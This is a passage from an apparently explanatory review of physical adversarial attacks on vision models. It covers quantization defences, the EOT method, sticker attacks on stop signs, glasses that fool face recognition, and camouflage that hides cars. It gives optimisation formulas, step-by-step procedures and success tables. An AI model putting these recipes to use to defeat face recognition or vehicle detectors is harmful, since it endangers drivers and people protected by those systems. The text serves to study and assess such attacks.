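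The defence works better on images that are nearly black and white. Most pixel values in the MNIST digits are close to 0 or 255, so if the defender keeps only two levels, a change of 76 leaves nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained seems to have learned to threshold its inputs in a similar way. A good result on digits is therefore weak evidence that the defence works on photographs of streets, which are full of intermediate shades.

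Rounding also interferes with the attacker's gradient calculation. The rounded value is constant between thresholds, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives BIM no direction to step in. The attacker can get around this with the approximate gradient that Athalye and colleagues used against other input transformations. A drawback for the defender is that lower colour depth turns smooth shading into visible bands and removes detail that the model may need.

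### Rounding inside the network

Engineers also round the numbers inside a neural network. A network normally uses 32-bit numbers for its weights and its activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Phones and small devices have limited memory and power, so developers often compress the weights to 8 bits or fewer. This changes the function that the attacker has to fool but leaves the input image unchanged.

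Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested whether such networks resist attack. They trained networks with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. In some they rounded only the weights, and in others both weights and activations. They then ran five attacks:

- the fast method, BIM and Carlini–Wagner, which use gradients
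- ZOO, which estimates each slope by changing one pixel value slightly and comparing the outputs
- SPSA, which estimates slopes by changing many values at once.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fast method, BIM and SPSA could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 of the pixel range, or about 8 levels.

| Network | No attack | Fast method | BIM | ZOO | SPSA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
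| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 1-bit weights only | 88% | 11% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 66% | 56% | 16% | 11% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 19% | 6% | 83% | 0% | 6% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 18% | 6% | 73% | 0% | 5% |

Rounding only the weights made almost no difference, even at 1 bit, so the milder 8-bit compression common on phones probably offers no protection either. The network with 1-bit weights and activations looks much stronger when tested only with BIM, which left it with 66% accuracy. SPSA, which had the same limit but didn't use gradients, left it with only 16%, so most of the apparent robustness came from BIM's gradients being of little use.

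The reason is again that rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so developers train these networks using a made-up slope for the rounding step, called a straight-through estimator. Gradient attacks use the same substitute, which may point them in the wrong direction. Carlini–Wagner worked better than BIM under these conditions, but the comparison is not quite fair because it had no limit on how much it could change each pixel value. Its largest change to any one value averaged 0.08 of the range on this network, compared with 0.03 for BIM.

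ZOO, by contrast, did poorly on the 2-bit network. It left accuracy at 83%, only 4 points below accuracy without an attack, while BIM cut it to 6%. A tiny change to one pixel value often leaves every rounded activation the same, so ZOO measures a slope of zero. At other times the change moves an activation to the next level and the output jumps, so ZOO measures a very large slope. A defender who tested the 2-bit network only with ZOO, or the 1-bit network only with BIM, would have overestimated its robustness.

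Some of the resistance may be real. On the house numbers, the network with 1-bit weights and activations kept 40% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 1% for the full-precision network. Carlini–Wagner reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to 6%, but again without a limit on how far individual values could change. Bernhard and colleagues thought that the loss of such networks was hard to optimise, in which case a better attack might have lowered accuracy further.

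Bernhard and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks of different precision. This could hinder an attacker who downloads a full-precision network and uses it to attack the compressed version in a device. The same small change can move an activation to a different quantization level in one network but not the other, and the gradients of the two networks often point in different directions. A defence that combines several networks of different precision gave promising results. But Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows the device's memory and hardware limits may be able to guess how its developers compressed the network and build a similar one to attack.

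## Do changes of distance and angle defeat the attack?

The 2016 photographs showed each print head-on, from roughly one distance, but a camera on a moving car records a stop sign from changing distances and angles. In July 2017 Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth, of the University of Illinois, argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes defeat the attacks known at the time. OpenAI replied five days later with Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), a method attackers still commonly use.

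### Stop signs at two distances

The Illinois researchers took 180 phone photos of real stop signs from a car window. They cropped the sign from 100 of these photos and computed perturbations against YOLO, a widely used object detector, using the fast method, BIM and L-BFGS (the 2013 attack). Because a detector outputs many boxes and scores instead of one label, they pushed its whole output towards zero so that it would detect nothing.

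The attack settings were deliberately strong, to show that even a heavy perturbation would fail. The fast method used ε = 51, about three times the largest value in the 2016 photo experiment, and BIM took 20 steps of 10 levels each.

They printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A 30-inch road sign is about 3.6 times as wide as an A4 sheet, so these distances correspond to about 1.8 and 5.4 metres from a real sign.

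| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Relative to unaltered | Destruction rate | Detected at 1.5 m | Relative to unaltered | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 100% | – | 28% | 100% | – |
| Fast method | 57% | 88% | 78% | 29% | 104% | 82% |
| BIM | 29% | 45% | 32% | 27% | 96% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 52% | 51% | 33% | 118% | 93% |

At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected signs altered with BIM less than half as often as unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it detected both almost equally often. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% between these distances.

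The Illinois researchers attributed this to scale. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so a sign three times as far away covers a third as many pixels in each direction. Each pixel then averages the light from an area that nine pixels covered before, which blurs any finer pattern. The perturbations computed against YOLO were fine-grained, so they should work only up close.

They concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances. If its software took a running majority vote over the video frames, correct readings would outnumber wrong ones. They expected the vote to be correct at first, because the attack is weakest when the sign is far away.

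They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detector error.

### How strong was the evidence?

At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, and an attack can't hide a sign that the detector would miss anyway. The published destruction rates match whole numbers of signs if the researchers counted only signs whose unaltered print YOLO detected at the same distance. If so, BIM hid 44 of 65 signs at 0.5 metres and 4 of 28 at 1.5 metres. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so BIM's perturbations did lose most of their effect at the longer distance.

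The low detection rate is a bigger problem for the majority vote. Voting can't help until the car is close enough for YOLO to detect ordinary signs reliably, which in this experiment was somewhere under the equivalent of 5.4 metres. Whether a car could still stop within that distance depends on its speed and braking distance.

Another result in the same paper is evidence against the idea that distance weakens attacks. The researchers computed perturbations of 30 other signs against a road-sign classifier, then tested the printed signs on YOLO. With the fast method, YOLO detected altered signs 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. The second figure comes from a small sample, in which YOLO detected two of the 30 altered signs and nine of the 30 unaltered ones.

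The Illinois researchers thought these perturbations worked better from further away because they were coarser. They acknowledged that a perturbation is most effective at a particular distance, not necessarily the shortest. That makes their argument less reassuring, because an attacker might be able to combine coarse and fine patterns in one sign.

They hadn't tried to build such a sign. They also admitted that their attack on YOLO needlessly targeted parts of the output that had nothing to do with stop signs, and that they had tested angles only briefly. In that test, YOLO labelled one altered print a toilet from a single angle, about 20 centimetres away. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether someone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

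### OpenAI's reply

The news site Quartz asked other researchers about the paper. Ian Goodfellow said its results showed that the altered signs did interfere with the detector, which is true of the close-up photographs. Nicolas Papernot, a frequent collaborator of Goodfellow's, expected a more sophisticated attacker to use a pattern designed to work from several angles.

In OpenAI's reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. His example was a photograph of a cat, altered so that Inception v3 classified it as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, which adds about 0.6 pixels to a width of 299, was enough to make "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

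He then computed a perturbation that kept working when he rescaled the picture. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described the method and compared three ways of attacking a cat photograph at zoom levels from 1 to 5:

- Ordinary PGD worked only at a zoom of 1.
- PGD against the five zoom levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 together worked at those levels but not between them.
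- EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, worked throughout.

The second result shows that an attack can overfit to a list of views just as it can to a single one. Athalye and Sutskever also made a version that withstood random rotation, shifts, noise and changes of brightness. Their printed images still fooled the network when they moved a phone camera around the prints.

### How EOT works

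BIM and PGD look for a perturbation that works on one exact image. EOT looks for one that works on average over many simulated views of that image:

maximise E[log P(y_target | t(X_adv))] − λ · E[‖LAB(t(X_adv)) − LAB(t(X))‖]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, and E means the average over all the transformations that the attacker allows for. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second is a perceptual penalty, which measures how different the altered and original images look in LAB after the same transformation. LAB is a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first version of the method used the familiar per-pixel limit ε instead of this penalty.

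The attacker can't calculate the average exactly, because there are infinitely many angles and distances. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random sample gives a usable estimate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the range of each transformation, such as rotations between −45° and 45°.
2. Draw a few transformations at random and apply each to the current image.
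3. Run the model on each result and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Trace each gradient back through its transformation to the original pixels. A rotated copy may need a brighter pixel in its top left corner, for example, and this step finds which pixel of the unrotated picture that is.
5. Average these gradients, take a step, and enforce the penalty or the limit.
6. Draw new transformations and repeat.

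New draws at every step keep the perturbation from overfitting to a few views, as it did with the five fixed zoom levels.

In his tutorial *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 2 to make Inception v3 classify a picture of a cat as guacamole. Rotating the picture by 22.5° undid the attack. He then used 300 steps of EOT with ten random rotations per step and ε = 8, and the network gave the guacamole label across the whole ±45° range. This took 3,000 gradient computations instead of 100. The tutorial doesn't test whether EOT would also work with ε = 2.

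### An example with two views

Suppose an image has two pixel values and the camera may see it in either of two views. The loss is linear in the pixel values in both views, with gradient (3, −1) in the first and (−1, 3) in the second.

An attacker who considers only the first view raises the first value by ε and lowers the second by ε. This raises the loss in the first view by 3ε + ε = 4ε. In the second view, the loss changes by −ε − 3ε = −4ε, so the model becomes more confident of the right answer.

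EOT uses the average gradient, (1, 1), and raises both values by ε, which increases the loss by 3ε − ε = 2ε in each view. To increase the loss by 4ε in both views, the attacker must raise each value by 2ε.

If we add a third view with gradient (−2, −2), the three gradients sum to zero, so the three changes in loss also sum to zero for any perturbation. The attacker therefore cannot raise the loss in every view, however large ε is.

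An image with thousands of pixel values gives the attacker more freedom. If the views had unrelated gradients of similar size, the gain in each view would fall by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of views. Covering 100 views would then take about ten times the ε needed for one, rather than 100 times. Real views presumably have something in common, which would further reduce the ε needed.

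### Results on pictures and printed objects

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok reported larger tests in the 2018 final version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They made 1,000 altered pictures and randomly changed their scale (from 0.9 to 1.4), rotation (up to 22.5° either way), position, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the transformed views.

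They then attacked three-dimensional objects. The attacker changes the colours on the object's surface, and the transformation renders the object from a random side against a random background. The average success rate over 200 such objects was 83.4%.

Finally, they printed two of the objects in 3D and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Printed object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
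|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

In *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), which announced these objects, labsix wrote that the turtle is "classified at every viewpoint" as a rifle. The photographs don't quite support that, although the network recognised a turtle in only two of them. When it didn't choose "rifle", it often chose something related, such as a revolver or a holster.

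The turtle is stronger evidence against the objection about angles than against the one about distance. The simulation used to design it varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. In the Illinois photographs, the distance varied by a factor of 3. The 2017 cat pictures covered zooms from 1 to 5, but they were flat images.

Athalye and his co-authors found that an attack generally needed a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of views. Withstanding rotations of up to 30° took a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifts and rescaling together, and three-dimensional objects generally needed larger perturbations than flat pictures. EOT also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work from views outside the chosen range.

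### From classifiers to detectors

OpenAI had fooled a classifier with pictures of a cat, while the Illinois claim was about a detector looking for stop signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues emphasized this difference in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Another group had used posters and stickers to make stop signs that fooled a road-sign classifier from several distances. The Illinois researchers ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

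Lu and colleagues suspected that the designers of the classifier test had removed the difficulty by cropping each frame to the sign and resizing the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. After resizing, a distant sign looks much like a close one, only blurrier. A detector rarely places its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern can land in a different part of the box each time. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence yet that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

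In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used five frames from each of 22 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They computed the gradient for every training frame, mapped it back onto a flat picture of the sign, and averaged the results. Then they changed each pixel value by one level in the direction of the average gradient's sign, and repeated this for hundreds or thousands of steps. This is essentially BIM's step with EOT's averaging, except that the views came from real videos.

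A tiny perturbation was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image, but a perturbation that worked across many frames had to be large and obvious. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected three signs with such perturbations. For the printed tests, the last column shows how often it detected a smaller real stop sign nearby.

| Pattern | Altered sign, added to video digitally | Altered sign, printed | Real sign |
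|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 | 109 of 187 |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 | 77 of 159 |
| Third, the most extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the third made a clear difference once printed. It worked best at long and medium range, where Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 22 of 140 frames and the real sign in 88 of 136. Close up, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 56 of 69 frames. In the July experiment, the attack on YOLO had been stronger close up, so the effect of distance depends on the pattern.

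That same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that they had fooled YOLO with stickers. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. They had to simulate a wider range of physical conditions for a detector than for a classifier.

Other researchers soon applied EOT itself to detectors. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the December sign from Illinois was so heavily altered, and stood out so little from its background, that even people would have trouble seeing it. Their own attack, on Faster R-CNN, changed only the red part of the stop sign and left the white lettering readable, though the changes were still easy to see.

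The strongest pattern made the detector report a person in 13 of 15 indoor photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles up to 60°. It failed at 60°, an angle the simulations hadn't included. A fainter version of the same pattern succeeded only twice.

Chen and colleagues also drove towards the altered sign from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign beside it. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in all 405 frames but the altered one in only one. In place of the altered sign, it reported a person in 190 frames and nothing in the other 214, so a majority vote over frames would not have detected the stop sign. However, the attackers had full access to this detector, and the pattern failed against most of the other detectors they tried.

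### What the exchange settled

By 2018 both sides had evidence that ordinary BIM examples stop working after small changes of view. The July paper was right about the attacks it tested, and its co-author David Forsyth told Quartz that it had examined only a small question. But changes of view are not a dependable defence, because an attacker can account for them when computing the perturbation. This usually makes the perturbation larger, and for detectors it made it plainly visible. The exchange did not settle how wide a range of views one printed pattern can cover.

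Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this range for patches. They built computer models of real scenes from photographs, placed a patch in each, and rendered the scenes from many positions. Patches made without EOT worked almost only near the view used to create them. Most of EOT's benefit came from simulating geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. Simulating blur and noise alone did almost nothing. Widening the simulated range helped at first, but beyond a certain point brought no consistent gain.

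They also printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs per object. The table shows how often the patch produced the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | 0–15° from the front | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

Success fell sharply beyond 3 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that 30 printed patches also became less effective with distance, as the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% when the camera moved back to 9 metres. The effect of angle is less regular, since the 66.9% at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because different objects contributed to different cells.

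Yuan and Zhang compared the photographs with a common shortcut, in which a flat picture of the patch is warped and pasted into an image of the scene. At steep angles and distances under 1 metre, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the printed patches succeeded in only 0.2% of the photographs. The pasted patch kept too much of the front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when photographed from the side.

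## Can an attack allow for printing, materials and cameras?

EOT optimises a pattern to work under changes of view, but a printer may still fail to reproduce its colours, and strong light may wash them out. Attackers have mostly dealt with these problems by making their patterns larger, coarser and easier to see.

### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried to fool face-recognition networks. When they altered whole faces digitally, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, its pixel values were off by an average of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much. They concluded that such an attack was far from practical.

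They therefore confined the changes to a pair of glasses frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. The weighted-sum model roughly explains why such a small area can be enough. If all the weights are equal in size, changing 6.5% of the pixel values by 123 levels moves the sum as far as changing all of them by 8. A printing error of 23 levels is almost three times the smaller change but less than a fifth of the larger one. The frames are visible, but glasses are common enough that a bystander may not find them suspicious.

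To make someone pass for a chosen target, Sharif and colleagues looked for the colours r that solve:

minimise Σ J(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so one pattern has to work across small changes of pose and expression. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight two penalties.

TV, or total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

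TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))²]

Suppose an attack adds vertical stripes that alternately raise and lower pixel values by 8 levels. If the stripes are one pixel wide, each column of the pattern differs from the next by 16. If they are eight pixels wide, only every eighth column does, so the total variation is an eighth as large, although every pixel has changed by the same amount. The penalty therefore steers the attack towards coarse patterns, which a camera is more likely to record.

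NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed palette and reduced the colours they found to a set of 30. For a single pixel of colour c, the score is its distance from each of these, all multiplied together:

NPS(c) = |c − p₁| · |c − p₂| · … · |c − p₃₀|

Because of the multiplication, a colour scores zero if it matches any of the 30. The whole pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

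Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from a Canon T4i camera. They tested one network that could identify 10 people and another that could identify 143. When the three weren't wearing the frames, both networks identified them correctly in every photograph.

| Wearer | Not recognised, 10-person network | Not recognised, 143-person network | Taken for the target, 10-person network | Taken for the target, 143-person network |
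|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 87.9% | 100% |
| B | 97.2% | 100% | 88.0% | 16.2% |
| C | 80.0% | 100% | 16.1% | 100% |

In digital tests against the same two networks, the frames had succeeded every time, both at hiding the wearer's identity and at impersonating someone else. On camera, hiding the wearer's identity still worked well, but impersonation succeeded in only 68% of photographs on average, and the rate depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. When Sharif and colleagues required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, wearer A's success rate fell from 87.9% to 48.5%, and the two rates near 16% fell to zero.

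Wearer C never escaped recognition by the smaller network in the ordinary frames, so his results on that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the image. He was the only wearer who had glasses on in the network's training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The eyeglass tests involved little variation in pose, distance or lighting, as Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, pointed out. Their own group wanted a pattern that would work on a road. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2:

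minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target)

The mask M is 1 where the stickers go and 0 everywhere else, so the attack can't alter the sky or the rest of the sign. The first term keeps the changes inside the mask small, and the second keeps them printable. The average runs over photographs xᵢ of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, along with synthetic variations. Tᵢ moves and warps the stickers to fit the sign's position in each image. Real photographs include effects the attacker might not think to simulate, such as how a particular sign reflects light.

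The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label to a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it in 100% of the laboratory photographs and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Its input was already cropped to the sign, an arrangement the Illinois researchers objected to.

Evtimov and colleagues also required the sticker pattern in their attack on detectors to work at any position in the frame. YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away, which the researchers considered too close for a car to respond.

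RP2 takes a lot of manual work. Jan and colleagues objected that the attacker has to collect new photographs for every object, and that RP2 had been tested on only five road signs.

### Patches

An adversarial patch doesn't depend on a particular picture. Jan and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Tom Brown and others, whose patch could fool a classifier in any scene but was obvious to people. The attacker can put a patch on an object, beside it or on the camera's lens.

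To hide people from a detector, researchers typically paste a patch into many photographs of different people, varying its size, angle and brightness. They find the detector's highest confidence that any object is present, adjust the patch to lower that confidence, and repeat. According to Bagley, Meakin and colleagues in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the total-variation penalty from the eyeglass attack is now standard in this calculation.

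It is less clear how much the smoothness and printability penalties help. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight of each and found that neither did much to widen the range of views in which a patch worked. Smoothness helped slightly at some distances, while printability made no consistent difference. But they ran this comparison in computer-rendered scenes, where printing could not distort the colours. It therefore shows that favouring printable colours does little to weaken the attack, and the penalty may still help on paper.

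### Learning what the printer and camera do

Programmers write transformations such as rotation, blur and brightness changes by hand, but Jan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the effects of printing and photography from examples. They printed and photographed 200 ordinary pictures, then trained an image-translation network to turn each digital file into an approximation of its photograph. To attack a new picture, they ran it through this network, used the simulated photograph as the starting image, and computed a perturbation for it with EOT.

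They compared this with other attacks on 102 pictures, which they printed on their Canon printer and photographed with their iPhone 6s from the front in normal indoor light. All the attacks targeted the least likely class, with ε = 30 unless the table shows a different value.

| Attack | Target class, digital | Target class, photographed | True class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 97% |
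| BIM | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| BIM, ε = 70 | 100% | 1% | 45% |
| RP2 | 100% | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 100% | 78% | 3% |
| Learned model (pix2pix) | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Learned model (CycleGAN) | 100% | 85% | 0% |

All six attacks succeeded every time in digital form, so a digital test couldn't have distinguished them. More than doubling ε for BIM reduced recognition of the true class but hardly ever produced the target class. EOT produced the target class in 78% of photographs without any increase in ε.

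The advantage over EOT is harder to interpret. The learned network predicts how a camera would change the original picture, but not what it would do to the perturbation, which Jan and colleagues add afterwards. They reasoned that a picture loses most of its detail the first time someone prints and photographs it, so one that already looks photographed should change less if printed and photographed again.

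Starting from a real photograph produced the target in 84% of cases, slightly less than starting from either simulated version, so accuracy does not seem to be the whole explanation. Jan and colleagues suggested that the network's distortions remove features of the original object, making the picture easier to attack. The comparison may also favour their method because the final picture contains the network's distortions as well as a perturbation of up to 30 levels.

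The patterns carried over well to other equipment. The learned method succeeded 90% of the time with a Motorola phone and 97% with a Xerox laser printer, which has a higher resolution than the Canon. EOT's success also rose with the Xerox, from 78% to 91%, so some of its losses came from the first printer. At an angle of 45°, the learned method still succeeded 62% of the time and EOT 33%. Changing the classifier reduced success more than changing the camera or printer did. The learned method's success fell to 54% on Xception, 37% on MobileNet and 35% on ResNet.

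### Rendering a whole car

A flat simulation poorly predicts how a pattern wrapped around a car will look, because the bodywork curves and reflects its surroundings. Attackers therefore use differentiable rendering, in which a program draws the car from a three-dimensional model and the attacker traces the gradient from the detector's output back through the rendering to the colours on the surface. The resulting pattern is usually called adversarial camouflage.

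*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds its model from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, coloured blobs. In the ordinary version, each blob can have a different colour from each direction, so an attack can give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which nobody could paint. *R-PGA* instead stores each blob's own colour, roughness, metallic quality and orientation separately from the light falling on it. The attack can change only the blob's own colour, and the program can show the same surface under different lighting.

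They also set out formally what can go wrong with any such simulation. Let T be the camouflage and c a set of conditions, consisting of the camera's pitch, its direction around the car, its distance and the lighting. The attacker solves:

minimise the average over c in C_sim of L(T, c)

Here L is the detector's confidence that it sees a car, and C_sim is the range of conditions that the simulator covers. Real conditions form a different set, C_real. If the simulator has no low evening sun, for example, the attacker can't prepare for it. Even under the same conditions, the distribution of rendered images, D_sim, differs from that of camera images, D_real. A simulator may include evening sun but render its glare on the paint incorrectly. These definitions separate the two kinds of error but don't measure them, so the attacker still has to test the pattern in front of a camera.

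Lou and colleagues add that the average can mislead. A pattern that leaves a 10% chance of detection from each of ten directions has the same average as one that always prevents detection from nine directions but never from the tenth. Their attack keeps a running score sᵢ of how hard each set of conditions has been, and picks conditions for the next step with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ). With τ = 1, the value they used, it picks conditions that score 2 points higher about seven times as often.

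They measured success by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cars a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A lower score means a more successful attack. In simulation, the camouflage reduced YOLOv3's score from 0.525 to 0.023. On a 1:24 model car, photographed about 1,200 times from 20 to 50 centimetres away, it reduced the score from 0.913 to 0.284.

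The detector's score fell further on the model car than in simulation, by 0.63 against 0.50, but this was only 69% of its original score, compared with 96% in simulation. The baselines were very different because the simulated test included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, in which YOLOv3 did badly even without camouflage. At the model's scale, 20 to 50 centimetres corresponds to only about 5 to 12 metres. The score on the model car also varied with lighting, from 0.185 in normal light to 0.303 in strong light and 0.364 in low light.

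Simulation poorly predicted how rival methods would compare on the model car. GCAC, GRAC and RAUCA-E2E had nearly equal scores in simulation, between 0.11 and 0.15, where lower is better. On the model car they scored 0.56, 0.63 and 0.35. A fourth method, ACTIVE, was weaker than all three in simulation but beat them on the model with 0.33. The new attack beat ACTIVE there by about 0.04.

The camouflage was much less effective against newer detectors, even in simulation. Lou and colleagues had computed it for YOLOv3, and it lowered DINO's score only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

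### Recent digital and physical tests

Bagley and colleagues built patches from thousands of small, single-colour clusters to limit the loss of fine detail with distance. The attack adjusts the shapes and colours of the clusters together. Applying the clusters to a finished patch gave no benefit.

In their digital test, they pasted patches into photographs of people and ran the detector YOLOv2 on them. They set its average precision without a patch at 100%. A patch of random noise lowered it to 92%, an earlier patch from 2019 to 25%, and the better of two cluster patches to 16%. Random noise lowered the score of another detector, DETR, further, to 78%, so some of a patch's effect may come from covering part of a person.

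For the physical test, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45° to either side, with a camera they don't name. The controls were a black screen and random noise. The cluster patches beat the 2019 patch at most distances and angles, but every patch tended to weaken with distance, and the results were erratic.

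Bagley and colleagues plotted the detector's confidence in these tests instead of average precision, so there is no percentage drop to compare with the digital result. When people moved around with the patches, the detector still found the people in most of the positions tested. The group also tested the patches physically against detectors other than YOLOv2, but judged the results not good enough to report.

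Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, also displayed their patches on a screen, in this case a phone's. Five volunteers held the phone in front of a commercial face-recognition camera, whose make the researchers don't give. The researchers had no access to the camera's software, so they computed the patches for three openly available networks. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the patch and 56% with another. With three earlier attacks, shown on the same kind of screen, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials. A plain black or white screen, or a random pattern, did not fool the camera.

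A screen avoids the printer's limited colours, and the researchers expected a patch would no longer need the smoothness penalty. But the 56% result came from the version with the penalty. With only five volunteers, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that smoothness helps with the camera as well as the printer.

Their digital tests measured how similar two recognition systems rated a patched face to the original, not how often the systems failed, so these results don't show how much success dropped between digital and physical tests either. The similarity scores were also a poor guide to how often a patch fooled the camera. On the online service Face++, the best new patch scored 0.755 and the best earlier one 0.784, but the new patch fooled the camera twice as often.

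Yuan and Zhang photographed their printed patches with a camera they don't name, and also tried the shortcut of pasting in a flat, warped picture of the patch. They used the same measure for both, so the results are directly comparable. Across all seven objects, the printed patches achieved a success rate of 45.3%, not far below the 51.7% predicted by the shortcut.

Despite that small drop, the shortcut made large errors in both directions. It greatly overestimated success at steep angles and close range, but from almost straight ahead it predicted only 50.0% success where the real patch achieved 62.6%. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle, its predictions were wrong by 19 points on average. Attaching the patch to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene cut the average error to about 6 points, although this method still overestimated success beyond 3 metres.

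Even a patch that still works after printing may work only where its maker designed it to. In rendered scenes, Yuan and Zhang moved patches between objects of the same kind, such as from one book to another book elsewhere. The attack's success rate fell almost to the rate with no patch.

### Visible patterns and faint perturbations

Adversarial stickers, glasses and patches show that an altered object can fool a model through a camera. They are much weaker evidence that a perturbation too faint to notice can do the same, because the attackers gave up faintness to get these results. A pattern with strong colours and broad shapes can still dominate its part of the image after the printer and lens degrade it considerably. A patch can also hide some of the object, which changing pixel values by a few levels can't do.

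Random errors partly cancel, so Sharif and colleagues' error of 22.9 levels doesn't prove that faint perturbations always fail. Such perturbations survived printing in some of the ballot tests and in Xu and colleagues' small experiment.

Yuan and Zhang's results hint that visible patches may be stronger than necessary, since adding a penalty on the overall size of the changes barely reduced success in rendered scenes. But unlike ε, a penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them, and the researchers didn't test whether a person could overlook the resulting patch. To learn whether a perturbation of 4 or 8 levels would still work on a road sign, someone would have to print one and drive past it.

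## Does fooling the model change what the vehicle or product does?

A driving system processes dozens of frames showing a stop sign as the car approaches, and it only has to decide to stop once. An attack that fools the detector in most frames may therefore leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by feeding the results of real printed attacks into a simulated car.

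### Stop signs in a simulated car

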